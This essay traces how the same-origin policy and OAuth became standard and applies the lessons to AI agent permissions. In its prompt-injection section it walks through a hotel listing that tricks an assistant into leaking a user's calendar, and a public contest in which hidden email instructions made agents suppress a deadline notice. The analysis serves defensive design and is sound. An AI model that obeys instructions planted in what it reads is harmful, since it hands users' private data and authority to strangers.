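# How OAuth and the Same-Origin Policy Became Standard, and What That Suggests for AI Agent Permissions

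## What problem do these conventions solve, and why do AI agents raise it again?

The same-origin policy and OAuth are two of the conventions that keep people's accounts and data apart on the web. The same-origin policy is a browser rule that generally prevents code from one origin (the scheme, host and port of a web address) from reading data belonging to another. If a person has her bank open in one tab and a stranger's site in the next, the site's code can't read her balance. OAuth is a protocol for delegated authorization, which means letting software act on someone's behalf with limited rights and without that person's password. For example, a website can use OAuth to import contacts from a user's Google account after Google asks the user to approve.

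Developers of AI agents now face a similar problem. An agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a task, call other services and act on the results. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects AI applications to tools and data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created by February 2026. People still disagree about what agents should be allowed to do with such tools and who should authorize it.

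### Who, what and how far

Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines what that person or program may do. Google's *Learn about authentication and authorization* illustrates the difference with a hotel clerk who checks a guest's ID (authentication) and then hands over a key that opens the guest's room, the gym and the business centre (authorization).

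Isolation limits what a piece of code can reach. The same-origin policy is one form of isolation, which the browser applies without asking the user. Another is the sandbox, a closed environment where a program can run without touching the rest of the machine.

A system can get one of these right and another wrong. For example, a service may verify which agent sent a request without establishing whether anyone asked for it.

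### Booking a trip with OAuth

Suppose Ruth has a meeting in Leeds on Thursday and asks an AI assistant to arrange the trip. The assistant has to read her calendar, find a train and a hotel that fit around her other appointments, and book them.

The crudest way to give the assistant access to Ruth's calendar is to give it her password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the specification for the version of OAuth now in general use, lists the problems with this. The assistant has to store the password, typically in clear text. It gets far more access to the account than it needs, and Ruth can't set a time limit. She can't shut it out without changing the password, which also shuts out every other program that has it. A break-in at the company behind the assistant exposes the password and everything it protects. Aaron Parecki, who wrote a widely read guide to OAuth, adds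 that an application that has the password can change it.

OAuth gives an application an access token instead of the user's password. The token is a string that a service issues and later accepts as proof of permission. On the service's side, the authorization server obtains Ruth's consent and issues the token, while the resource server holds her calendar and checks the token each time the assistant makes a request. One company often runs both servers, but they can be separate. When Ruth connects her calendar, the assistant sends her browser to the authorization server. She signs in there, so the assistant never sees her password. She then gets a consent screen, the page where a user approves or refuses the access an application requests.

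She approves one or more scopes there, each a named set of rights attached to a token. The broadest one in Google's *Class CalendarService.ScopeConstants*, a reference page for programmers, lets an application "See, edit, share, and permanently delete all the calendars you can access". A much narrower one, "View events on all your calendars", is enough for planning Ruth's trip. The assistant would need a wider one only to write the train times into her calendar. Google advises developers to wait until the user presses "Add to Calendar" before requesting calendar access. A token for the calendar also doesn't give access to her contacts.

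This is a big improvement on the password, but scopes are still coarse. Even the narrow one covers all of Ruth's calendars, and Google has no scope for "this week only" or "only for booking trips". Scopes describe kinds of data and operations, but not the purpose. They also don't define what Ruth herself may see. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that OAuth in general, despite its name, handles the delegation of access, and that the service needs another system to decide what rights the user had to delegate.

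Most of these tokens are also bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Anyone who copies Ruth's token out of a log file can read her calendar until the token expires.

### The confused deputy

Narrow scopes help when an application has too much access, but they do much less when an application with the right access uses it for the wrong person. Security researchers call a program a "confused deputy" when it is tricked into using its legitimate rights for someone who lacks them.

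The name comes from a "nearly true" story in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write in that directory and let it overwrite the bills.

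Each check worked as designed. Hardy blamed the fact that the compiler had two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the staff who installed it, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. Staff tried adding a command for switching between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry permission to use it. Customers would then have had to supply a capability for the billing file, but they didn't have one.

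An AI agent that serves a whole company can go wrong in this way. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to show all employee salaries. The user has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, for administrative work, and it fetches the figures. Formally, the set of permitted accesses contains the pair (agent, database) but not (user, database). In the travel example, a colleague of Ruth's might ask a company-wide assistant where the finance director is going on Friday. In principle, the solution is for the agent to act with the permissions of the person asking. One way to arrange that is to have each user grant the agent a separate token.

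### Prompt injection

Ruth's own assistant, which holds only the tokens she gave it, would pass that test. It is still not safe, because other people write some of what it reads.

To choose a hotel, the assistant has to read listings, reviews and confirmation emails, nearly all written by strangers. Suppose one listing says that guests must paste their appointments for the next three months into the special-requests box to hold the rate. If the model follows that instruction, the assistant uses one token to read the calendar and another to send the appointments to the hotel. This is prompt injection, in which an AI model mistakes text in the material it reads for instructions it should follow.

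The calendar's resource server receives a valid token with the right scope, and the booking service receives a normal booking with a long note attached. Ruth approved both connections on a consent screen. The same-origin policy would have stopped code on the hotel's page from reading her calendar in the browser, but the hotel needs no code here because the assistant has legitimate access to both services and carries the data across.

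Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way around authorization, a variant of the confused deputy in which untrusted content gets the agent to act with the user's authority. In their account, an email inbox is both something the agent has permission to read and a source of hostile instructions. Each time the agent attempts an action, they want the system to check whose authority the action uses and for what task. Much current practice instead relies on a broad credential from the start.

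People disagree about how much of this better models could fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is pessimistic. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database will treat whatever the visitor typed as data. A language model has no equivalent, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and Ruth's request and the hotel's listing are both just text. David C calls such models "inherently confusable" deputies, doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the risk, and would rather have ordinary, predictable code limit what the system can do.

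Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which a flow of information is judged by the norms of its setting. They argue that an attacker can always construct a setting in which a forbidden flow looks proper, and that a defender who tightens the norms enough to prevent this will block flows that really are proper. Ruth's assistant, for example, would be no good at booking hotels if it ignored every request on a hotel's page, because hotels do ask guests for arrival times and special requirements. The argument concerns the model's judgement, though, and leaves open how much a limit outside the model could achieve, such as one that stops calendar contents from ever going into a booking form.

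For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 AI models. Each entrant controlled one item that the agent would read, such as an email or a web page, and usually had to make the agent do something harmful without any sign of it in the agent's reply. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a fake marketing message instructs the agent to mark a notice about a critical deadline as read and leave it out. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

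Entrants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely have this information, and Dziemian and colleagues regard those figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist better. However, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest. Even a 0.5% success rate means about one success in 200 tries, and the owner of a hotel listing can try again on every assistant that reads it.

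Password sharing has come back as well, though OAuth already offers an alternative. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, says that people commonly give agents their personal and work passwords, and that developers give agents long-lived keys because that is the fastest way to get something running. Asking Ruth to confirm every step wouldn't protect her either, because people who see too many requests start to click "allow" by reflex. Some basic questions are still open. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a consultation paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asks what would count as strong authentication for an AI agent.

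### Who writes the rules, and when a rule is standard

Several organisations write or maintain conventions of this kind. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops the internet's technical protocols, including OAuth 2.0, and publishes them after public review and community agreement. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) is a membership body that publishes web standards, including several for browser security features. The Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG), which the main browser makers steer, maintains the continuously updated HTML standard. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) describes the foundation as a non-profit international body that maintains standards for authentication and authorization. Its best-known standard, OpenID Connect, adds sign-in to OAuth. The Linux Foundation gives open-source projects, including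 MCP, a legal home that no single company owns.

A written standard is a text that one of these bodies has published. A de facto standard is a practice that most implementers follow, whether or not a standards body has written it down. The two can differ because none of these bodies can force a company to adopt anything. OAuth 2.0 was a de facto standard before it was a written one. By Parecki's account, Facebook, Google, Salesforce and others built their services around a draft from July 2010 and rarely went back to update them, while the IETF published the final text only in October 2012. A written standard can also fail to become a de facto one. OpenID, a 2005 scheme that gave each person a web address to log in with, had a specification but, according to *How we got here* (Haidar, 2026), almost no users, because typing an address to log in was too much trouble.

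For comparing cases like these, a convention has become standard when most implementers follow it and departing from it has serious consequences, such as broken websites, lost customers, or a service that refuses the connection. Publication is a poor test. The implementers are browser makers for the same-origin policy, and online services and application developers for OAuth. Both conditions are needed, because a popular habit that is easy to drop can fade as quickly as it spread, and a rule that most implementers don't follow is only one company's terms of business, even if breaking it has consequences. The test does not measure how well a convention protects anyone. Ruth's assistant can use OAuth exactly as every other application does, and the hotel can still end up with three months of her appointments.

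## How did browsers come to share the same-origin policy?

The same-origin policy began as Netscape's rule for its own browser. In February 1996 Netscape released Navigator 2.0, the first browser to run JavaScript, a programming language whose code arrives inside a web page and runs on the reader's computer. A script could read the page it came with, including the links and anything the reader had typed into a form. Navigator 2.0 could also show several documents at once, in separate windows or in frames within one window. Without a restriction, a script from one site could therefore read a page from another.

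Brendan Eich, the Netscape programmer who designed JavaScript, created the same-origin policy to prevent this. In *The Same-Origin Saga*, a conference talk summary, Eich (2012) recalled doing so "under duress" for versions 2, 3 and 4 of the browser.

### The attacks of 1996

The original rule required a script and the documents it examines to come from the same server. In *THIS is the official word*, a newsgroup post of 29 February, Eich (1996) compared it to the rule for Java, the other language Navigator ran, and admitted that version 2.0 had a bug in enforcing it. The check failed on directory listings, the pages of links that a browser generates to show what is in a folder. Another check happened to block the original test page, which hid the bug. Eich was answering a developer who complained that Netscape just patched holes one at a time as people found them.

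That gap exposed the reader's hard disk. *JavaScript: The Definitive Guide*, a programmers' manual, explains the method in a chapter from the Navigator 3.0 period. A script opened a window on the disk's top folder, read the links in the listing and followed them until it had the whole directory structure. A script could also open about:cache, a built-in page that lists the files the browser has stored, and learn which sites the reader had visited. The window could be an invisible frame of zero height, and the script could send out what it found in the hidden fields of a form.

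Other attacks worked without reading a second window. A script could submit an invisible form by email, which revealed the reader's email address to the recipient. One bug let a page leave code running after the reader had moved on, and the code could check every second which page she was viewing and report it. Another let a script choose the file in an upload box, so a page could have sent her password file to a stranger.

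*JavaScript bugs exposed* (Ingram, 1996) quoted a San Jose Mercury News story saying that the bugs were forcing Netscape to replace a version only four weeks old. On 11 March, NASA's incident response team advised people not to visit untrusted sites with any version of Navigator 2.0, and to go back to version 1.1 or use another browser. Stikvoort (1996) passed the bulletin on to Dutch universities and research institutes in *Netscape 2.0 Security Risks*. Navigator 2.0 had no switch for turning JavaScript off, so the bulletin included a small program, written at Stanford, that erased JavaScript's keywords from the browser's program file. Netscape posted version 2.01 on 13 March, according to Weinstein (1996), a Netscape employee answering a question on a security mailing list. The new version closed many of the known holes and let users turn JavaScript off.

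People found new holes almost at once. In version 2.02, Netscape added a much more general restriction that stopped a script from reading the properties of any window or frame, or of anything inside it, if the contents came from a different server. This blocked a class of attacks, including ones nobody had thought of yet. It also protected companies' internal sites, because a script from the internet could otherwise have opened a window in an employee's browser and read pages behind the firewall.

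Writers still disagree about whether the policy dates from 2.0 or 2.02, partly because Netscape's own manuals differ. *Advanced topics*, a chapter of the Navigator 3.0 guide, attributes it to "version 2.02 and later", while *JavaScript Security*, from the Navigator 4.0 guide, has "version 2.0 and later". A third Netscape paper, *JavaScript Security in Communicator 4.x*, reconciles them by dating the policy to 2.0, "with necessary coverage fixes" in 2.01 and 2.02. Eich's post confirms this, since he wrote it before either fix and described the rule as present but partly broken. Ruderman's *The Same Origin Policy*, a page from the Mozilla project, which grew out of Netscape's code, also dates it to 2.0. So the rule existed from February 1996, and it covered other sites' windows in general from 2.02. Some accounts wrongly put 2.02 in 1995, but the README file that Netscape (1996) shipped with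 it is dated 29 April 1996.

### Which addresses match

Netscape defined an origin as the part of a web address that gives the protocol, the host and any port number (a port is a numbered channel on a server). The IETF later published an exact procedure for determining an origin in RFC 6454, *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011). The browser puts the protocol and host in lower case. If the address has no port, the browser uses the protocol's standard one, which is 80 for http and 443 for https. Two addresses have the same origin if their protocol, host and port are all identical. An address without a host gets a new identifier that matches nothing else.

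For the page `http://shop.example.com/basket`, the triple is (http, shop.example.com, 80). Other addresses compare with it as follows.

| Address | Same origin? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `http://shop.example.com/help/returns` | Yes | The path doesn't count |
| `http://shop.example.com:80/basket` | Yes | 80 is the standard port for http |
| `http://shop.example.com:8080/basket` | No | Different port |
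| `https://shop.example.com/basket` | No | Different scheme, and so a different port |
| `http://www.example.com/basket` | No | Different host |
| `http://example.com/basket` | No | Different host |
| `http://example.com/basket`, after both pages set `document.domain` to `example.com` | No, but scripts may read across | The document.domain exception |

Netscape's own table gave a different result for the second row. It listed an address without a port and the same host with ":80" as a mismatch.

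The scheme matters because an attacker who controls a network, such as a café's Wi-Fi, can alter any page that arrives over plain http. If `http://example.com` and `https://example.com` shared an origin, the altered page could read the encrypted one.

The last row of the table exists because large sites spread their pages over several hosts. A script may set a property called `document.domain` to a shorter ending of its own host name, which the browser then uses for its checks. A page on `shop.example.com` can choose `example.com`, but it can't choose `otherexample.com`. In Netscape's version, only one of the two pages had to do this. An attacker could serve a page from `www.attacker.example`, shorten its domain to `attacker.example`, and then change the internet's name records so that `attacker.example` pointed to a company's internal server. The two names would match, so the browser's check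 would pass. Mozilla's programmers prevented this by requiring both pages to set the property, which the internal server's page would never have done.

The exception is still hazardous, and Zalewski (2008) calls it a "security tarpit" in *Browser Security Handbook, part 2*, a survey he wrote at Google. Once two parts of a site agree to use the shorter name, any other part of the site can claim it and interfere with both. He also found that Firefox 2, Safari and Chrome let a page shorten its domain to just an ending such as "com".

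### Data tainting

The policy also blocked legitimate scripts. A developer couldn't put a debugging script on her site for other people to use on their own pages, and nobody could write a script that followed links from site to site. In its chapter on data tainting, *JavaScript: The Definitive Guide* argues that reading private data does no harm until a script sends it somewhere, so a better browser would let scripts read freely and control what they send.

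Eich had announced such a plan in his February post. He distinguished "source control", which limits what a script may read, from "destination control", which limits where it may send what it has read. Destination control looked manageable in JavaScript because a script could send data out only by requesting a web address or submitting a form. Netscape built the idea into Navigator 3.0 as an experiment. It was an early form of information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go. Researchers now propose information-flow control for AI agents.

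Each server's data had its own taint code. Form contents, cookies, links and the page's address carried the code from the start. The browsing history had a special code because no server had a right to it. Anything that a script computed from a tainted value, even a substring, inherited the taint. If the script then tried to send the value to a server that didn't own it, Navigator displayed a dialog box that let the user allow or block the transfer. A site could remove its own taint from a value but not another site's.

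Following copies like this is fairly easy, but a script can learn a secret without copying it. Suppose a hostile script can read a four-digit PIN in a bank's form. It counts from 0000 to 9999, compares each number with the PIN, and stores the matching number in a new variable. That variable now holds the PIN but carries no taint, because its value came from the script's own counter.

Netscape responded by tainting the script as well. Each window had a "taint accumulator", which collected the taint code of any value that a script tested in an "if", "for" or "while" statement. Before sending anything, Navigator compared the codes of the accumulator, the data and the destination server. Two codes were compatible if they were equal or if one of them was empty. In the PIN example, the data has no code, but the accumulator holds the bank's code and the destination is the attacker's server, so Navigator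 warns the user.

The accumulator had to account for indirect ways a script could leak data. For example, a script could write an image tag into the page with the user's history in the image's address, and the browser would send out the history when it fetched the image. Navigator therefore carried taint into any HTML that a script wrote. It also carried taint through code that a script scheduled to run later, kept tainted values out of cookies, and treated everything from Java as private, even when it wasn't.

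Users had to turn tainting on by setting an environment variable, or on a Macintosh by editing the program's resources with a special tool. Those who did could expect many more warnings than they wanted. The manual gives this as one of the main reasons Netscape left tainting off, since the company didn't yet have an interface that handled the warnings well. The accumulator probably added to the warnings. It kept a foreign code until the page unloaded, and all windows from the same origin shared it, so a script that had once tested another site's data could set off a warning whenever it later sent anything, even harmless data.

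The manual predicted that tainting would be the default in Navigator 4.0. Netscape instead removed it from that version, saying signed scripts were more secure. *Lessons in history*, an unsigned blog post, calls tainting much worse than the same-origin policy, because a script could still pass on what it had observed about the data. That is a little unfair, because the accumulator existed to stop this. But tainting would have protected data only on the routes out of the browser that Netscape had listed, and Netscape had already missed several holes in a much simpler rule.

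### Signed scripts

Netscape Navigator 4.0 kept the same-origin policy but let trusted authors request exceptions. A developer digitally signed a script to prove who had written it and that nobody had altered it since. When the script needed to do something the policy forbade, it requested a named privilege. Netscape's later guide, which survives as Oracle's *JavaScript Security*, lists several. "UniversalBrowserRead" let a script pass the same-origin check for any document, "UniversalFileRead" let it read any file on the disk, and "UniversalSendMail" let it send email in the user's name.

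The browser checked the signature and, if necessary, showed the user a dialog box with information about the author. If the user agreed, the privilege lasted only until the function that had requested it finished. The design was careful in some ways, since a script could hold a dangerous privilege for only a few lines of code.

But JavaScript let any script on a page redefine the functions of any other, so an unsigned script could rewrite a signed one and use its privileges. Netscape therefore treated every script on a page as signed only by those who had signed all of them. A single unsigned script cancelled the signatures of all the others, unless the developer put it in a separate layer of the page. Developers could avoid some of the work of signing by serving pages over an encrypted connection, which Navigator treated as equivalent.

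Anupam, Kristol and Mayer (1999) wrote in *A User's and Programmer's View of the New JavaScript Security Model* that signed scripts were "not yet very popular", partly because ordinary users found it hard to understand what they were granting. A user who saw a request for UniversalBrowserRead had to decide whether to trust a company with every page in her browser, even if she only wanted to use one button.

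Anupam and colleagues at Bell Labs designed their own replacement. Each page would list the sites whose scripts could read it, and could mark particular items, such as a credit card form, as private even from those sites. A shop could let a partner confirm a sale without showing the partner the card number. They built this into Netscape's published source code, delivered it in March 1999 and expected it to appear in Navigator 5.0, which Netscape never released.

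### Why the crude rule lasted

The same-origin policy required no action from developers or users. It applied to every page, including those whose developers had never heard of it, and users didn't know it was there. Tainting required users to change a setting and then answer warnings sensibly. Signed scripts required developers to obtain certificates and users to understand privileges.

Both alternatives also fell back on the same-origin policy, which Navigator applied when tainting was off or a script was unsigned. Most people therefore lost nothing when Netscape dropped tainting or developers ignored signing. The exceptions were the few who wanted to write web-based debuggers and crawlers, and they could work around the policy by asking other developers to install the tool on their own sites.

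Tainting may have been workable. Netscape never shipped it as a default, and nobody knows whether a better interface would have cut the warnings to a tolerable number. The episode suggests only that a protection requiring frequent user decisions starts at a severe disadvantage against one that requires none, even if the second is cruder.

### Why other browsers copied it

Microsoft's JScript was a clone of JavaScript, but Internet Explorer 3.0 lacked Navigator 2.02's general same-origin rule. A page open in Internet Explorer could therefore load the user's Windows Start menu folder into a hidden frame and see which programs were installed. *JavaScript: The Definitive Guide* lists the missing rule among the incompatibilities between the two browsers.

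Internet Explorer 4.0 had a version of the same-origin policy. Microsoft's *PRB*, a 1998 support note for developers getting "Permission denied" errors, explains that a script in one frame can't access another if the two documents come from different second-level domains. In effect, `shop.example.com` and `www.example.com` counted as one site. This was looser than Netscape's rule, which separated them unless a script set `document.domain`.

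No standards body had published anything for Microsoft to follow. Microsoft more likely copied the policy because both browsers ran the same pages and so faced the same attackers. The Bell Labs group had found in 1997 that a script could keep running after the user left its page and report every address the user visited and everything typed into forms, including card numbers. Encryption didn't help, because the script took the data before the browser encrypted it. CERT/CC's *JavaScript Vulnerability* (1997), an alert from a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, warned that several browsers were affected and advised people to install a patch or turn JavaScript off.

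Compatibility also gave browser makers a reason to adopt the same rule. Scripts that ran in Navigator already had to obey Navigator's rule, so a rival could adopt it without breaking them. Browser makers knew that a stricter rule would break pages. When Netscape extended the origin check in Communicator 4.0 to forms that scripts refer to by name, its documentation warned that existing code might stop working. A looser rule would have left users open to attacks that the competitor had stopped. This explanation is an inference, but it fits what both companies did, and it suggests that a browser maker choosing a rule by itself in 1997 would have chosen one close to Netscape's.

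The browsers' policies were similar but not identical. In *Vulnerability in Netscape & Microsoft Web browsers*, Reiner (1998) called both companies' controls "pitifully ad hoc" and showed that a hostile page could replace the contents of a frame inside another site, with no obvious sign to the user. He found the flaw in every version with frames that he tested. Communicator 4.07 fixed another hole. According to Computerworld's *Communicator security fix posted*, that hole exposed the addresses in the browser's cache, roughly what the about:cache trick had exposed in 1996.

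Ten years later Zalewski concluded that there was "no single same-origin policy", only a set of superficially similar mechanisms. Internet Explorer still ignored the port when one page tried to read another, but checked it when a script requested data from a server. Every browser ignored both port and protocol for cookies, the small pieces of text that sites use to recognise a returning visitor. Some browsers let a web page saved to the user's disk read every other file there.

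### What the written standard admits

The IETF published RFC 6454 in December 2011, almost sixteen years after Navigator 2.0. By then every major browser had some form of the policy, so Barth was mostly describing what they did. He wrote that the model "evolved largely organically" and that the choice of scheme, host and port is in some sense a "historical artifact".

Barth illustrates this with a university that gives students web space at addresses such as `https://example.edu/~student/`. All the students share one origin, so a script on one student's page can read another's. The grades system at `https://grades.example.edu/` is safe only because it has its own host name. Anupam and colleagues described the same problem in 1999 in an online mall, where the pet shop's scripts could read a credit card number as the customer typed it into the toy shop's checkout. A rule that separated the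 shops would be better for the mall, but browsers don't separate pages within an origin, so a page without a privilege can usually get it through another page in the origin that has it. Barth therefore advises designers to grant privileges to whole origins or not at all.

The standard also confirms that the policy mainly restricts reading. A page generally may not read data from another origin, but it may send data there, and it may use images, style sheets and scripts from anywhere. Blocking all requests to other origins would stop people from following links, but allowing them makes possible an attack called cross-site request forgery. A hostile page makes the reader's browser send her bank a request to transfer money, and the browser attaches the cookie that proves she is logged in. The page can't read the bank's response, but the transfer can go through without that. The browser acts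 as a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, and browsers took many years to limit the problem with SameSite cookies.

RFC 6454 lets each browser decide how to treat files on the user's own disk, and it leaves the details for particular features to other standards such as HTML.

### Loosening the rule

By the mid-2000s, web pages had become more like programs. A script could use a browser function called XMLHttpRequest to fetch new data from its own server without reloading the page. Developers wanted to fetch data from other companies' servers too, but the same-origin policy blocked this. Developers could have their own server fetch the data and pass it on, though this was slow.

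Many developers used a loophole in the policy called JSONP. The policy stops a page from reading data from another origin but lets it run scripts from there. Suppose a page needs a share price from `prices.example`. It defines a function, `showPrice`, that displays whatever it receives. It then adds a script tag whose address requests the price from `prices.example` and includes the name `showPrice`. The server replies with a line of JavaScript, `showPrice(24.50)`, and the browser runs it as part of the page.

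This worked in every browser without anyone's permission, which explains its popularity. It also gave the other server complete control of the page, since a script from elsewhere runs with all the page's rights. If someone broke into `prices.example`, they could replace the price with code that read the user's passwords. The server supplying the data was also at risk, because any site could add the same script tag and the browser would normally attach the user's cookies. A server that returned private data this way could expose it to any site the user visited.

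Browser makers then added two official ways for pages to communicate across origins. The function postMessage lets a page send a message to a page from another origin in a different window or frame. The sender can specify which origin may receive the message, and the browser tells the recipient which origin sent it. Neither page gets direct access to the other. But the recipient has to check the sender's origin itself, and a page that doesn't will accept messages from any origin.

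Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS), which the W3C developed, deals with data on servers. Suppose a script on `https://planner.example` wants timetable data from `https://trains.example`.

1. The browser sees that the origins differ and adds a header to the request, naming `https://planner.example` as the origin.
2. If an ordinary link or form could already have caused the same request, the browser sends it straight away.
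3. For anything else, such as a request to delete a record, the browser first sends a "preflight", a short question asking whether this origin may make this kind of request. If the server doesn't agree, the browser never sends the real one.
4. The server answers the real request. If it wants the script to see the answer, it includes a header called `Access-Control-Allow-Origin`, which contains either `https://planner.example` or an asterisk meaning anyone.
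5. The browser checks the header and gives the answer to the script. If the header is missing or lists another origin, the script gets an error, although the server may already have acted on the request.

By default, the browser leaves out the user's cookies. If the script's request includes them, the script can read the response only if the server names the script's origin, instead of using the asterisk, and sends a second header that allows cookies.

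With CORS, unlike tainting and signed scripts, the owner of the server that holds the data decides whether to share it, and the user has no part in the decision. If the owner has never heard of CORS, the server sends no header and its data stays as private as before. The same-origin policy remained the default, and only sites that wanted an exception had to do any work.

Browser makers still took years to agree. Zalewski's handbook reported that an early version of CORS was dangerous for sites that changed data in response to simple read requests, which many sites did even though the rules of the web discourage it. Mozilla dropped the feature from Firefox 3. Microsoft built an incompatible scheme into Internet Explorer 8 that was safer but less useful because it never sent cookies. Zalewski described an "ongoing feud" between the two camps and couldn't tell which would win. Firefox 3.5 and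 Safari 4 then adopted the W3C's design, and Microsoft followed in Internet Explorer 10. The W3C gave CORS its final approval in January 2014, and by then all the main browsers supported it.

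## How did OAuth replace the sharing of passwords?

CORS lets the owner of a server decide which other sites' pages may read its data. It doesn't help a user who wants another company's program to fetch her data for her. In 2006, a program that offered to do this usually asked for her password.

Sites offered to import a new member's contacts if she typed in her Gmail address and password. Twitter applications required users' Twitter passwords to show them statistics about their accounts. In *Announcing OAuth 1.0 Public Draft 1* (Messina, 2007), designer Chris Messina complained that this taught people to fill in anything that looked like a Gmail login box, on any site.

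Several large companies had already solved the problem for their own services. Flickr, a photo-sharing site, issued each application its own token, and users could limit what the token allowed or cancel it. Google had AuthSub, Yahoo had BBAuth, AOL had OpenAuth and Microsoft had a scheme for its Windows Live accounts. According to Parecki, Facebook gave each application a secret and made it sign every request with a hash, a short code computed from the request and the secret.

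These schemes were similar, but code written for one didn't work with the others. Messina's example was the developer of Dopplr, a small site for sharing travel plans, who had to pick one scheme or write code for all of them. Most developers in that position asked users for their passwords instead.

### A half-page draft

Blaine Cook, Twitter's lead developer, began looking for a better method around November 2006. Twitter wanted to let people log in with OpenID, a scheme that used a personal web address as a login. But Twitter's API, the interface other programs used to connect to it, required a username and password, and OpenID users wouldn't have a Twitter password. Ma.gnolia, a bookmarking site, had the same problem with its OpenID members, who couldn't use the small desktop programs that worked with the site.

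In April 2007 Cook wrote that he wanted something like the Flickr, Google and Yahoo schemes, but "published as an open standard". He and Messina had by then brought in Kellan Elliott-McCrea of Flickr, who had recently written code for Google's and Amazon's schemes. Elliott-McCrea wanted to send photos from Flickr to Twitter without asking users for their Twitter passwords.

In *Flickr, Twitter, OAuth*, a post on his blog Laughing Meme, he recalls what happened next. Late one night, over whiskey, they worked out the smallest set of features compatible with the existing protocols and wrote it down in half a page. He calls this "pattern extraction". Experts in security and usability later revised the text, but he says that many of the night's decisions survived, including some of the mistakes. Flickr launched the feature he had wanted a little over two years later.

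The group, which included Larry Halff of Ma.gnolia, set up a mailing list, and people from Google and AOL joined. Eran Hammer-Lahav became the editor. The project was first called OpenAuth, which was also the name of AOL's scheme. When Messina announced the first public draft in September 2007, five small companies had pledged to adopt it: Ma.gnolia, Twitter, Pownce, Jaiku and Dopplr. Messina thought that anyone could design such a protocol, and that the hard part was persuading companies to use the same one.

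The group settled version 1.0 in October 2007. Google and Yahoo adopted it within about a year, but Facebook never did. Twitter was slow to adopt it. In an August 2008 comment quoted by Willison (2008), Cook said he had started OAuth because he feared that a popular Twitter API would spread passwords all over the web. The API had become popular before OAuth was ready, and many users' passwords were now "scattered pretty carelessly around the web". Microsoft had released yet another scheme of its own that March, and Willison remarked that life would be a lot simpler if the company just supported OAuth.

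### How OAuth 1.0 worked

The IETF published the protocol in April 2010 as an informational document, not a standard. *The OAuth 1.0 Protocol* (Hammer-Lahav, 2010) explains it with the example of Jane, who keeps her holiday photos on one site and wants another site to print one. The printing site has already registered with the photo site and received a key, which identifies it, and a secret. In the original version, the exchange then went as follows.

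1. **Request token.** The printing site sends the photo site a signed request and gets back a request token with a secret of its own. This token stands for one request for permission. It doesn't open any photos.
2. **User approval.** The printing site sends Jane's browser to the photo site, with the request token in the address. Jane signs in there and approves. The photo site marks the token as approved and sends her browser back.
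3. **Access token.** The printing site returns the request token in another signed message. The photo site cancels it and issues an access token, also with a secret.
4. **Signed calls.** The printing site asks for the photo. It includes its key, the access token, the time, a random string that it has not used before, and a signature.

The signature comes from a function called HMAC-SHA1, which combines a secret key with a text to produce a short code:

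`signature = HMAC-SHA1(client secret & token secret, base string)`

The printing site received the client secret when it registered, and the ampersand joins the two secrets. The base string contains the type of request, the web address and all the parameters in a fixed order. For Jane's photo it begins `GET&http%3A%2F%2Fphotos.example.net%2Fphotos&file%3Dvacation.jpg`. The photo site, which has both secrets, computes the code itself and refuses the request if the codes differ.

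Neither secret is sent with the call, so someone who copies the call from a café's Wi-Fi can't change it to ask for a different photo. They can't send it again either, because the photo site rejects a random string that has already been used. The access token in OAuth 1.0 was therefore not a bearer token, which anyone who has a copy can use. This protection mattered when many sites still ran without encryption, although an eavesdropper could read the photo in transit.

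Signing was also the part developers hated. Both sides had to build the same base string, which meant sorting the parameters and encoding special characters in a particular way. A space had to become `%20`, though many web tools wrote it as a plus sign. Parameter values were encoded twice, so an equals sign inside a value ended up as `%253D`. One wrong character gave a completely different signature, and the mismatch didn't show where the error was.

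OAuth 1.0 had no scopes. Messina had compared it to a valet key, which lets an attendant park a car but not open the boot. Hammer-Lahav acknowledges that the protocol alone cannot limit access this way, and advises each service to devise its own method. Twitter's version distinguished only between applications that could read and those that could also write.

### The flaw of April 2009

The original exchange did not ensure that the person who approved a request was the person who had started it. CGISecurity's *OAuth Session Fixation Security Flaw Discovered* reproduces an advisory that describes how an attacker could exploit this gap. The following example applies the attack to Jane's photos.

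1. The attacker opens his own account at the printing site, which is honest, and asks it to connect to the photo site.
2. The printing site obtains a request token and tries to send him to the approval page. He doesn't go there. He copies the address, which contains the token.
3. He gets Jane to click on that address, perhaps by putting the link in a glowing review of the printing site.
4. Jane arrives at the real photo site, which asks whether the printing site may see her photos. She approves.
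5. The attacker goes back to the printing site with the saved request token. The site exchanges it for an access token and connects Jane's photos to his account.

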